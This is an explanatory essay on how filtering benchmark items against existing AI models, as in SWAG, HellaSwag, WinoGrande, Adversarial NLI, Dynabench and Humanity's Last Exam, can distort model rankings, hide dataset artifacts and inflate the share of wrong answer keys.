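# Does filtering benchmark tasks against current AI models distort measured progress?

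## How does filtering a benchmark against models work, and why did researchers adopt it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers give to AI models to compare them and track progress. Benchmark builders often write more items than they publish. They run one or more existing models on this larger pool and keep the items that those models answer wrongly. This practice is called adversarial filtering, and a model used this way is called a filter model.

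Suppose a team writes 1,000 questions, the best current model answers 700 correctly, and the team publishes the other 300. That model scores zero on the published test, although it answered 70% of the original questions. If a newer model then scores 40%, readers cannot tell from the score alone how much of the 40 points comes from greater ability and how much from the way the team picked the 300.

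Researchers first adopted filtering to address a different problem. By 2018, several groups had found that models could pass tests of language understanding with very little understanding, because the people who wrote the items had unintentionally left clues in them. These clues, called annotation artifacts, are patterns in a dataset that let a model find the answer without the skill being tested. One affected dataset was SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which a model must say whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A program that only counts short runs of words answered 67% of the items correctly, compared with about 34% for guessing.

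### SWAG: wrong endings that a classifier cannot spot

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) designed *SWAG* to avoid such clues. Each item gives the start of a scene from a video caption, such as a woman sitting down at a piano on stage, and four possible continuations, one of which is the real next caption. The wrong continuations were hard to produce because people who write them fall into habits, and a language model that writes them has a recognisable style. The team therefore had a language model write 1,023 for each scene, far more than they needed, and then searched among them for ones that a classifier could not tell from the real caption.

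The search runs in rounds, with nine wrong endings assigned to each scene at any time. In each round, the program randomly splits the scenes, 80% for training and 20% for testing, and trains a classifier on the larger part to tell real endings from generated ones. In the smaller part, a wrong ending is too easy if the classifier rates it below the real one. The program replaces up to two of these per scene with endings from the 1,023 that the classifier rates higher. It then draws a new split, trains again, and repeats until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

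Zellers and colleagues deliberately used a shallow classifier. It combined four small models based on length, how probable the wording was, word choice and patterns of common words, which together captured little besides style. The researchers reasoned that style should not reveal what happens next in a video, so anything the classifier learned had to be an artifact. Filtering reduced the classifier's accuracy from about 60% to close to chance. Crowd workers then reviewed the real ending alongside five generated endings that had survived filtering, and the team dropped generated endings that workers called gibberish or ranked too highly.

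SWAG appeared with 113,000 questions. People got 88% right and the best model got 59.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. An early warning sign was that a model shown only the endings, without the scene, scored 42.9%. The team wrote that "subtle artifacts still likely remain".

### HellaSwag: the same loop with stronger models

BERT, a language model from Google, came out about two months later and soon passed 86% on SWAG. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated this result by training and testing BERT on versions of SWAG with parts hidden or shuffled. BERT's score fell from 86.7% to 74.8% when the scene was hidden. It fell to 60.4% when the words of every ending were also shuffled into random order, which was still slightly higher than the best model's score with the full text at SWAG's launch.

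Much of the problem came from the pool of candidate endings. When the team reran the filtering loop on SWAG's old endings with BERT-Large as the filter model, accuracy settled at about 75%, well above chance. The small language model that wrote those endings had left traces in so many of them that no selection could remove them all. When GPT, an early OpenAI model, wrote the endings instead, BERT's accuracy dropped below 30%.

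HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write wrong endings and BERT-Large to filter them, and it added how-to articles from the website WikiHow to the video captions. On the WikiHow items, filtering lowered BERT's accuracy to 35% when endings were one sentence long but only to 50% when they were three, since a longer text gives its generator more chances to make a mistake. The team settled on two sentences. Filtering also kept some "wrong" endings that were good continuations, so people at first got only 60% of the video items right. Several rounds of human checking raised that to 94%.

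At launch, people scored 95.6% on HellaSwag and BERT-Large scored 47.3%. To estimate how long the test would remain difficult, Zellers and colleagues also built trial versions with weaker filter models. BERT-Large scored 63% on the version filtered with the smaller BERT-Base. Extrapolating from the models of 2019, they estimated that reaching human-level performance would take more than 100,000 years of computing on a single graphics card, unless algorithms improved. In March 2023, less than four years later, OpenAI reported a score of 95.3% for GPT-4, about level with the human score.

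### AFLite and WinoGrande

SWAG's loop needs a model to generate wrong answers, and it retrains a full filter model in every round. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), from the same two institutions, wanted a method that needed less computation and worked on questions that had already been written. They started from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written puzzles about pronouns. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. By 2019, models were scoring around 90% on a variant of the set.

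Crowd workers wrote 77,000 new questions of this kind, in pairs, and about 53,000 survived a check by other workers. The team then ran an algorithm called AFLite, for lightweight adversarial filtering:

1. Turn each item into a list of numbers. The team trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 6,000 of the items, discarded those, and recorded RoBERTa's internal representation of each of the other 47,000.
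2. Draw 10,000 items at random, train a simple linear classifier to predict the right answer from the numbers alone, and let it answer every item it did not train on. Do this 64 times, with a new draw each time.
3. Score each item by the share of these held-out answers that came out right.
4. Remove the 500 highest-scoring items, as long as they score at least 0.75, and return to step 2. Stop once a round turns up fewer than 500 such items.

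Whether AFLite removes an item depends on the other items in the pool as well as on the item's own content. In one item it removed, William climbs only beginners' walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" was weak. The following example uses AFLite's real settings but invented results for that item. When 40,000 items are left, each of 64 classifiers trains on 10,000 and answers the other 30,000, so about 48 classifiers answer the William item. If 42 of them get it right, its score is 42/48, or 0.875, which makes it a candidate for removal. Each round removes at most 500 items, so it survives the round if 500 others score higher. In the next round, the classifiers train on a pool with fewer items of the same type, and only 34 may get it right. Its score would then be 0.71, which is too low for removal.

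The clue in the William item is emotional tone, since a negative word goes with the climber on the easy wall. No single word reveals the answer, and Sakaguchi and colleagues note that filters based on word counts have trouble with such patterns.

About a quarter of the pool, 12,282 items, survived the filtering. People got 94.0% right and RoBERTa 79.1%, while guessing would get 50%. WinoGrande is a milder case than the 300 questions in the example above, because an item that the classifiers get right 70% of the time can stay, but it has followed a similar course. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists GPT-4 at 87.5%, and *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) records 91.2% for UNICORN, "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". The 2022 paper also points out that many of the filtered sentences are not proper Winograd schemas. AFLite could discard one half of a pair and keep the other,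 which removed the safeguard that a small change of wording flips the answer. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the items have no partner, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* puts the share at slightly more than half.

### Removing artifacts or hiding them

A filter of this kind may remove only the artifacts it can detect. Sakaguchi and colleagues measured how far RoBERTa's representation separates items whose answer is option 1 from items whose answer is option 2. The KL divergence between the two groups fell from 2.53 to 0.12 after AFLite, while removing items at random left it at 2.51. But this measure uses the same representation that AFLite used to filter, so the drop shows that AFLite worked on the patterns RoBERTa's features express and doesn't show whether it removed any others.

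A footnote in the WinoGrande paper reports that RoBERTa did no better than chance on the test when trained only on the 9,248 training items that survived filtering. The 79.1% came from training on nearly 41,000 items, most of which AFLite had discarded, and a random sample of about 10,000 of those 41,000 was enough for 74.7%. So RoBERTa learned something from the discarded items that worked on the kept ones. It could have been the skill the test is meant to measure, or a shortcut that the filter had made less common in the test but not eliminated.

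Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, gave AFLite a theory. Fix a representation of the items, Φ, and a family of classifiers, M. The bias of a set of items S is the average accuracy that classifiers from M reach on held-out parts of S when Φ is all they have to go on. The ideal filter would find, among all subsets of at least some minimum size, the one with the lowest bias. There are far too many subsets to try. The bias, however, breaks up into a sum over single items:

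R(Φ, S, M) = (1/|S|) · Σ p(i)

Here p(i) is the chance that a classifier gets item i right when i was not in its training data. Removing the items with the highest p(i), batch by batch, is a practical approximation to the ideal. The definition counts a pattern as bias only if Φ expresses it and M can use it, so the method does not target other patterns.

Experiments by Le Bras and colleagues provide the best evidence that filtering removes real shortcuts. If AFLite does remove them, a model trained on filtered data should do better on tests where the shortcuts fail. They trained one RoBERTa model on the 182,000 SNLI items that survived filtering and another on the full 550,000. On HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on overlapping words and similar surface cues, the model trained on filtered data scored higher on all three parts: 94.1% against 88.4%, 46.3% against 28.2%, and 38.5%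 against 21.7%. A model trained on a random subset of the same size did worse than both. The advantage did not carry over to seven other categories of diagnostic items, where the filtered and full versions scored within three points of each other and neither was consistently ahead. In image recognition, a model trained on a filtered 40% of ImageNet scored 10.4% on a set of difficult photographs, compared with 8.5% for a random 40% and 20.6% for the full collection.

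They also filtered SNLI more aggressively, three times over, with features from progressively stronger models. Accuracy, in per cent, came out as follows:

| Features used by the filter | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, second sentence only | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 92.6 | 72.0 | 88.1 |
| ESIM with GloVe (weakest) | 78.9 | 53.6 | 82.3 |
| BERT | 71.4 | 49.5 | 80.3 |
| RoBERTa (strongest) | 62.6 | 48.5 | 77.8 |

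The middle column shows how well RoBERTa does when it sees only the second sentence of each pair. Nobody should be able to tell from that sentence alone whether the first implies it, so on a clean test RoBERTa would get about one in three right. Filtering removed much of the excess over that level, but even the strongest filter left about 15 points. In the last column, "people" means the original annotators, whose agreement with the official answers fell by ten points after filtering. Le Bras and colleagues concede that the method may remove items that are legitimately easy along with the flawed ones. AFLite also tends to keep items whose labels people dispute.

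Some of the sharpest objections came from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute. In *Competency Problems* (2021), they argued that in a proper test of language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the answer. The word "amazing" makes a film review more likely to be positive, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a sarcastic one. They then modelled the effect of a slight bias in the people who collect items. Suppose there are two possible labels, and a writer who sees a feature paired with the "wrong" label rejects the item with probability r. Among the items that remain, the feature goes with the "right" label with probability 1/(2 − r).

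Even a small r matters. At r = 0.1, the probability is 52.6% instead of 50%. That difference is indistinguishable from luck if the word occurs 300 times in a dataset, but it is three standard errors above chance if the word occurs 3,250 times. Collecting more data in the same way therefore reveals more artifacts, and a filter with a cutoff such as 0.75 has little effect on clues this faint. Models do respond to faint clues. Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a model trained on SNLI, and words with a strong statistical link to a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 points compared with weakly linked words. Their standard is severe, and hardly any naturally written text would meet it, but it shows why filtering has no obvious stopping point.

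Roy Schwartz, who had helped build SWAG, came to a more pessimistic view. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022), he and Gabriel Stanovsky describe an arms race between models and datasets. They call the fight against spurious correlations a "lost battle" in the subtitle, and suggest that the field reconsider building large training sets at all.

HellaSwag's later history is a fairly direct test of who was right. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) audited its 10,042 public validation items. When they deleted the question or replaced it with "Lorem ipsum" filler, about 68% of model predictions stayed the same. That figure includes items that a model got wrong both times, so accuracy is the better guide. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, scored 62% with the question and 47% without it, which is about what BERT-Large scored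 in 2019 with the question and after training on HellaSwag. Qwen 2.5 32B, a larger model from Alibaba, scored about 92% with the question and 70% without it.

Memorised test items could explain part of this, but Chizhov and colleagues blame the items themselves, and their other findings support this explanation. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to annotate every item and had people check a sample. The annotations identified grammatical errors or typos among the wrong endings in 68.6% of items and in the correct ending in 24.1%. They also identified implausible wrong endings in 85.1%. This implausibility was intended, because the designers wanted endings that people would find ridiculous, but later models can also reject them without even reading the question. The filter left in clues that BERT-Large could not detect, and stronger models could later use them.

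### Filtering for difficulty

Newer benchmarks often filter for another reason, which is that unfiltered tests are too easy. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of bookkeeping work that the companies Mercor and Ramp released in July 2026. Accountants wrote 599 candidate tasks, grouped into simulated companies. Frontier models scored so well on the full set that it was hard to tell them apart. The team therefore ran three of them, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and ranked the simulated companies by the average score on each one's 16 hardest tasks. The ten with the lowest averages became the benchmark, with 160 tasks in total. The top model at launch, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria. Benchek and colleagues acknowledge that their selection may have lowered the scores of the three models used for filtering and of models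 related to them.

That procedure includes no check for artifacts. A task stays if the three models struggled in its world, whatever the reason. *ActuBench* (Schmidt, April 2026) did much the same with exam questions for actuaries. Schmidt generated 200 multiple-choice items, ran 50 models on them and kept the 100 with the lowest average accuracy. He calls this "a standard move in benchmark design" and cites Humanity's Last Exam as one precedent. The same 50 models then made up the leaderboard, and four of them scored 98% on the items he had kept.

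## Does a filtered test compare models fairly?

Researchers use benchmarks mainly to rank models, and filtering can change the ranking. In the earlier pool of 1,000 questions, the filter model, A, answers 700 correctly. A second model, B, might also answer 700 correctly but share only 100 of its 300 mistakes with A. A third, C, might answer 750 correctly and share 200 of its 250 mistakes with A. The published test consists of the 300 questions that A got wrong, so A scores 0%, B 67% and C 33%. B comes first, although C did best on the full pool, because most of B's mistakes were on questions that the filter removed.

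Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that a model can lead a filtered leaderboard by making different errors from the filter model, even if it doesn't make fewer. A developer could deliberately aim for different errors, for example by training a new model only on text that the filter model never saw. Bowman and Dahl worry that such incentives slow research and produce false claims of progress.

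Bowman and Dahl also argue that a reading comprehension test should cover all the skills that reading requires, including those that current models already have. Filtering tends to drop items that test these skills, so a later model that lacked one of them might lose few points for it. They conclude that collecting items current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient to create a useful benchmark".

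Bowman and Dahl's alternative to filtering is expensive. Detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% on an ordinary test takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting a rise from 80% to 81%. They estimate that 500,000 items with ten human labels each would cost more than $1 million, even under optimistic assumptions. Filtering avoids much of that cost by discarding items that nearly every model gets right, which helps explain why benchmark builders kept using it.

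### What a score of zero means

In a 2022 workshop talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman extended the argument from rankings to the scores themselves. A model scores zero on a test built from its own failures, however capable it is. Even if it fails only one question in ten thousand, a team with enough time can collect enough failures to fill a test. A team could also collect reading questions that a person had answered wrongly and report that the person scores 0% at reading. Bowman concluded that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as a measure of performance.

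This applies in full only to the filter model, and only when the test contains nothing but tasks that model failed. Other models' scores carry some information, but they depend on both ability and similarity to the filter model, and the score alone does not show how much each contributes.

Bowman also worries about how people use low scores. He calls unjustified negative claims about what AI systems can do "underclaiming", and he gives three reasons to avoid it. A scientific field should not accept claims without good evidence. Companies that find researchers' assessments of their systems unreliable may stop listening to warnings about bias and other harms. And some of the most serious effects of language technology, such as mass unemployment or surveillance, will come from systems that work very well. Preparing for these effects takes years, and researchers who underrate current systems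 are likely to start too late.

### Eighteen filter models

The main early experiment on these questions came from Bowman's own group. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 language models and four existing datasets: the sentence-pair dataset SNLI, its more varied successor MNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They ran AFLite, the algorithm behind WinoGrande, with each model in turn as the filter, and then gave all 18 models each of the resulting tests. They filtered only the test items, trained AFLite's classifiers on separate data, and averaged the results over several runs.

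Filtering with a stronger model made the tests harder for almost every model. On the full MNLI test, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%, where chance is about 33%. Scores fell less on the two common-sense datasets, and most models stayed far above chance.

The models' ranking changed with the choice of filter, most on MNLI and SNLI. On the common-sense datasets, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied too. Phang and colleagues also compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank on the test filtered against that same model. Nearly all of the models fell, typically by several places. The rest were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom and kept their rank.

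Filtering also tended to keep items whose labels people disagreed about. Five people had labelled each item in MNLI and SNLI, and the majority label counted as correct. The stronger the filter model, the less those people agreed on the items that survived, whereas they agreed strongly on the items that AFLite removed in its first round. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the surviving items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. In each case, comparisons between models came to depend on the items whose official answers were most open to dispute.

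Phang and colleagues offer a milder explanation for the unstable rankings. A strong filter leaves mostly items that all the models find hard, so their scores cluster near chance and their order depends on small random differences. A rough calculation supports this explanation. On the hardest version of MNLI, nearly all the scores lay between 35% and 45%, so with 18 models, the average gap between neighbors in the ranking was about 0.6 points. If 1,000 items remained, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the ranking would probably be unstable even if the filter were perfectly neutral.

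But noise does not explain why models fell in the ranking when the filter was built on them. Random error would have moved mid-table models up about as often as down, and none moved up. The experiment is therefore good evidence that filtering is biased against the model used to build the filter, and weaker evidence that it distorts the order of the other models.

The team suggests filtering with several different models to spread the disadvantage. This would cost more and would not solve the problem of disputed items, because every strong filter favoured them. They also advise against using the filter model's own score to show how hard a test is.

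All 18 models were small, with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the team trained each one on the task before testing it. The team did not include GPT-3, the largest well-known model of the time. The results show that the bias can occur, but its size may be quite different for today's general-purpose models.

### Tests that move with the models

Other researchers, many of them at Facebook, proposed rebuilding tests continually to address the limits of fixed ones. In their method, called model-in-the-loop collection, people write new items while a model answers them, and the items the model gets wrong go into the test.

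*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) built a harder counterpart to SNLI by having people write items that a model got wrong. A crowd worker received a short passage and a label, such as "definitely correct", and wrote a statement to fit that label. The model then immediately labeled the statement. If its answer matched the assigned label, the worker could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. If it didn't match, at least two other people checked the item. The test contains only checked items that the model got wrong. After each round, the team trained a stronger model on the new data and used it in the next round. Workers wrote against BERT in the first round and groups of RoBERTa models in the second and third.

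BERT scored 0% on the first round's test because the test contained only examples it had got wrong. RoBERTa scored 19.3% on the second round and 20.4% on the third, well below the 33% expected from guessing. Its scores were above zero only because workers had faced a randomly chosen copy of RoBERTa on each attempt, and the copies did not all make the same mistakes. BERT is weaker than RoBERTa on ordinary tests, but after similar training it scored 32.6% and 33.4% on the same two rounds.

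The gaps remain uneven even when every model has trained on data from all three rounds. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ordinary MNLI for comparison:

| Model | MNLI | Round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.0 | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet | 89.6 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa | 91.0 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

RoBERTa leads BERT by 5 points on MNLI, by 16 points on the round that targeted BERT, and by less than a point on the two rounds that targeted RoBERTa. XLNet, which was never a target, overtakes RoBERTa on those two rounds. Each round's test has 1,000 or 1,200 items, so gaps of a point or two could be chance. The later rounds are also harder for all the models, which narrows the gaps. Still, this is the pattern we would expect if Bowman and Dahl are right. Nie and colleagues themselves infer from these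 results that the three models have different weaknesses.

Human writers also left clues in the items. The passages added very little to RoBERTa's scores on the second and third rounds. It scored 46.3% and 42.8% when trained and tested without them, within three points of its scores with them. Nie and colleagues attribute the small difference to the difficulty of the tests.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a public platform that Facebook launched in September 2020 to apply the method. The paper's argument starts from saturation, when the best models score so close to the top that a test no longer separates them. Models had saturated GLUE, a collection of language tests, within a year, yet they still failed on simple examples. Kiela and colleagues wanted each new round to start from the best current models, so that the test would get harder as the models improved.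 Meta AI's launch announcement, *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), even said that the process "cannot saturate".

Dynabench also offered a different measure of progress, the validated model error rate, which is the share of all the examples people write that fool the model and that other people confirm as correct. On the platform's hate speech task, it was 44%. A model does not start from zero on this measure, because the examples it gets right also count. In Adversarial NLI, the rate fell from 18.3% against BERT to 8.1% against the first RoBERTa models, and workers needed nearly twice as many attempts per passage. The lower rate reflected RoBERTa's improvement, while RoBERTa's 19.3% accuracy on the kept items made it look worse than guessing. But the rate also depends on the writers' skill and the difficulty of the passages.

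Kiela and colleagues anticipated much of the criticism. They accepted that the data may depend too heavily on the target model, and recommended using several models with different designs. They also suggested scoring new models on all past rounds and on good fixed tests, as well as on the latest round. To the question of how the method can account for models that do not exist yet, they answered, "Obviously, we can't". They were less cautious about absolute scores, and took GPT-3's near-random result on Adversarial NLI as evidence that models were still far from human performance. Bowman later warned against this kind of inference.

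### How far repeated rounds can go

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) ask whether more rounds keep producing better models. They assume that developers can always reduce the error rate on the current data to a small value ε, but no further, and that annotators can find all of a model's errors.

Let ε be 5%, so the first model is wrong on 5% of the data. The organisers mix these errors in equal parts with the original data and train a second model on the mixture. The second model may be wrong on at most 5% of the mixture. Half of the mixture is the first model's errors, so the second model is wrong on at most 10% of them. Both models are therefore wrong together on at most 0.5% of the original data. The organisers then train a third model in the same way and let the three vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two models are wrong, which reduces the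 error rate from the order of ε to the order of ε².

Further rounds may not reduce the error, because each earlier set of errors makes up a smaller share of the mixture as rounds accumulate. A new model can then fail on old items again and still meet its overall target. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any weighting of the rounds and the votes, there are cases where the error never falls below ε²/8. Running the three-round process three times and combining the results reduces the error to the order of ε³, but this takes nine rounds of human work.

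These limits describe the worst case. To see whether they matter in practice, the team simulated the process on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and on SNLI. In both, the average error levelled off above zero, even though the team had kept only items that a model could learn. By contrast, *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI* (Kiela, 2022) describes an experiment by Eric Wallace and colleagues in which people wrote items for 20 rounds and the models kept improving. That experiment used only ten passages, chosen partly to make saturation possible, so it is weak evidence about larger collections.

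The theory also covers wrong labels, which directly affect fairness. Suppose 40 of 1,000 items have labels chosen by coin flip between two options. A good model will disagree with about 20 of those labels, and it may make 10 real mistakes on the other 960 items. A filter that keeps only these 30 apparent failures produces a test in which two-thirds of the items have arbitrary labels, compared with 4% in the pool. Shirali and colleagues prove that this concentration can last for many rounds when the share of random labels is well above ε. Human checking reduces the risk. In a sample of Adversarial NLI items, a linguist flagged only 3% to 4% as ambiguous or debatable.

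### Contests alongside ordinary tests

Bowman and Dahl suggest using an ordinary benchmark for frequent testing and saving adversarial methods for periodic contests, in which people try to find valid failures in each of several systems and compare how hard that is. Every system then faces attacks aimed at its own weaknesses, so none has the filter model's disadvantage. This comparison is close to Dynabench's fooling rate, and Kiela and colleagues also wanted to keep fixed tests in use. The two groups still disagree, mainly about whether to publish the collected failures as a benchmark. Bowman would rather use the failures to analyse and train models and to learn which topics a carefully written test should cover.

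Contests need continuing work and money, and Dynabench's later history shows how hard these are to sustain. Meta handed the platform to MLCommons, an industry consortium, in 2022, according to Contextual AI, a company that Kiela co-founded. By the time MLCommons announced a working group for it, the platform had more than 1,800 registered users and 500,000 contributed examples. It later hosted other kinds of competition, including DataPerf, which evaluates datasets and methods for building them, and MLCommons then merged the two projects into one group. In mid-2025, the group's page, *Data-centric ML*, still listed finding a "sustainable funding model" among its goals. Without new rounds, a moving benchmark becomes fixed. The three published rounds of Adversarial NLI still consist of items that BERT and RoBERTa got wrong.

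## How did selection shape Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2?

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is probably the best-known test that accepts a question only after current models have failed it. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released it in January 2025. It has 2,500 academic questions, about two-fifths of them in mathematics. The published rules for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from March 2025, are different, although it has a reputation for working the same way.

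### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions for HLE. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author. Each question had to get past a panel of models before any reviewer saw it (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Every question went to four models: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. The text-only questions, about 86% of the exam, also went to OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, which could not read images. OpenAI therefore made four of the six models that filtered the text-only questions.

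The entry rule for Humanity's Last Exam depended on the type of question. If the answer was a short exact string, such as a number or a name, every model had to get it wrong. A multiple-choice question, which needed at least five options, could still be accepted if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed to answer about 13,000 questions correctly. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve those questions. According to the *Nature* version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), about 6,000 candidates remained before organisers and experts approved the final set. The organisers also kept a private set to detect models that had trained on the public questions.

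The 70,000 attempts did not necessarily involve different questions. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for instance by adding answer options. HLE therefore partly used model-in-the-loop collection, like Adversarial NLI.

On the finished Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%, with margins of error of about one point. These models were used to filter the questions, but they scored above zero partly because a model can answer the same question differently on a second run. They can also guess multiple-choice answers correctly. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the exam, so if each had five options, blind guessing on them alone would score 4.8% on average. Three of the four models scored less than that, which is possible because the filter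 had removed many of the questions they would have guessed correctly.

DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model and close rival of o1, was not used to filter the questions. It scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, half a point above o1's score on the whole exam and well within the margin of error. This shows no sign of a large penalty for o1, but the comparison is weak because the two models took different sets of questions and R1 may share many of o1's weaknesses. Claude 4 Sonnet, a later model that was also not used as a filter, scored 7.8%, so models left out of the filtering do not necessarily score high.

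Phan and colleagues state that the low scores on Humanity's Last Exam are "partially by design" and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. They could have run the models again and removed any questions the models answered correctly the second time, but they chose to keep them.

### Why wrong answers pass the filter

As with the coin-flip labels in the earlier example, filtering makes wrong official answers more common, because a model that gives the true answer counts as having failed, which helps the question pass the filter. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answer keys and all of these passed. They would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 27%. Only 9,500 of the 66,500 sound questions would pass, or one in seven. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real error rate among the attempts. Even if reviewers approved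 wrong-keyed questions only half as often as sound ones, wrong keys would still make up about 16% of the final exam.

Phan and colleagues did not ask reviewers to check a full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes, and relied on later audits and on a programme that invited the public to report errors.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a re-examination of Humanity's Last Exam, gives an example of the kind of error that a model filter favours. The question concerns a technique in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asks for the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The official answer was "less than 1", because of tiny rounding differences in computer hardware. In theory the rate is exactly 1, so a model that understood the method and answered 1 would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question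 pass the filter.

### How many answers are wrong?

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, audited HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Its experts, working with AI tools that search the literature, found published evidence that directly conflicted with about 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

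One of the disputed questions asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only about five atoms of it, that it would probably be a solid, and that published lists of the Earth's noble gases don't include it. FutureHouse blamed the requirement that questions defeat the models, which it said encouraged trick questions, and the little time reviewers had to catch mistakes.

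The organisers give a lower estimate, an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes two rounds of auditing in which students from leading American universities fully solved samples of 200 questions. Auditors, organisers and the original question writers then discussed each suspected error until they agreed. After the first round, the organisers removed or revised questions with similar faults. The 15.4% estimate comes from the second round.

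A separate review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, with several experts per question, put the share of disputed questions at about 18%. When the organisers counted every question that even one expert disputed, the figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. They argue that a lone reviewer can miss a decisive old paper, and that some answers come from laboratory experience that a literature search would not confirm. Some multiple-choice questions also require only the most plausible option listed.

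These are fair points about FutureHouse's method, since a conflict with one published paper doesn't prove an answer wrong. But the organisers' method is biased in the other direction, because the people who settled each dispute included the question's author, who had a stake in keeping it. Even 15.4% would be a high error rate for an exam on which the first models scored under 10%.

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the explanation separately, while several AI models tried each question eight times. In-house experts made the final decisions and accepted 668 questions as released. Two teams of experts then proposed repairs for the faulty ones. This produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 labeled "uncertain". Some revisions affected only the explanation, which plays no part in scoring,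 and "uncertain" often meant that the experts could not verify an answer, so 668 should not be taken as the total number of sound questions.

To measure the effect, Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after revision. "Corrected items" are those in which they changed the question or the answer. Scores are in per cent:

| Model | All items, original | All items, revised | Corrected items, original | Corrected items, revised |
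|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

GPT-5.2 gained about 10 points overall and 38 on the corrected items. If nothing else in the test changed, corrected items must make up about 26% of it, and most other models' gains imply the same share. That is well above 15.4%, but it includes fixes to notation and unclear wording as well as to wrong answer keys. The errors had lowered every model's score but barely affected their ranking.

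The gains may be somewhat too large. Zhai and colleagues used disagreement between models and the official answer as one reason to re-examine a question, so they were more likely to find wrong official answers that lowered the models' scores than ones that raised them. Models also proposed some of the repairs, which may have pulled the new answers towards those that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, but only an audit by people who had not seen any model's answer could rule this out.

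### What ARC Prize removed from ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is the second version of a puzzle test that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has two tries to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first version. Three months later, Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, launched the second version, on which AI systems scored close to zero.

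In its launch announcement, ARC Prize (2025) lists one removal based on AI results. It took out of the evaluation sets every task that entrants had solved in a 2020 contest on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. Most successful entrants had used brute-force search, in which a program tries combinations of simple grid operations until one reproduces the examples. The best single entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but the entries together solved 49%. *ARC-AGI-2*, a summary by the research group Epoch AI, also describes the removed tasks as open to brute-force search. The published rules do not support the common account that ARC Prize dropped whatever the systems of 2024 could solve.

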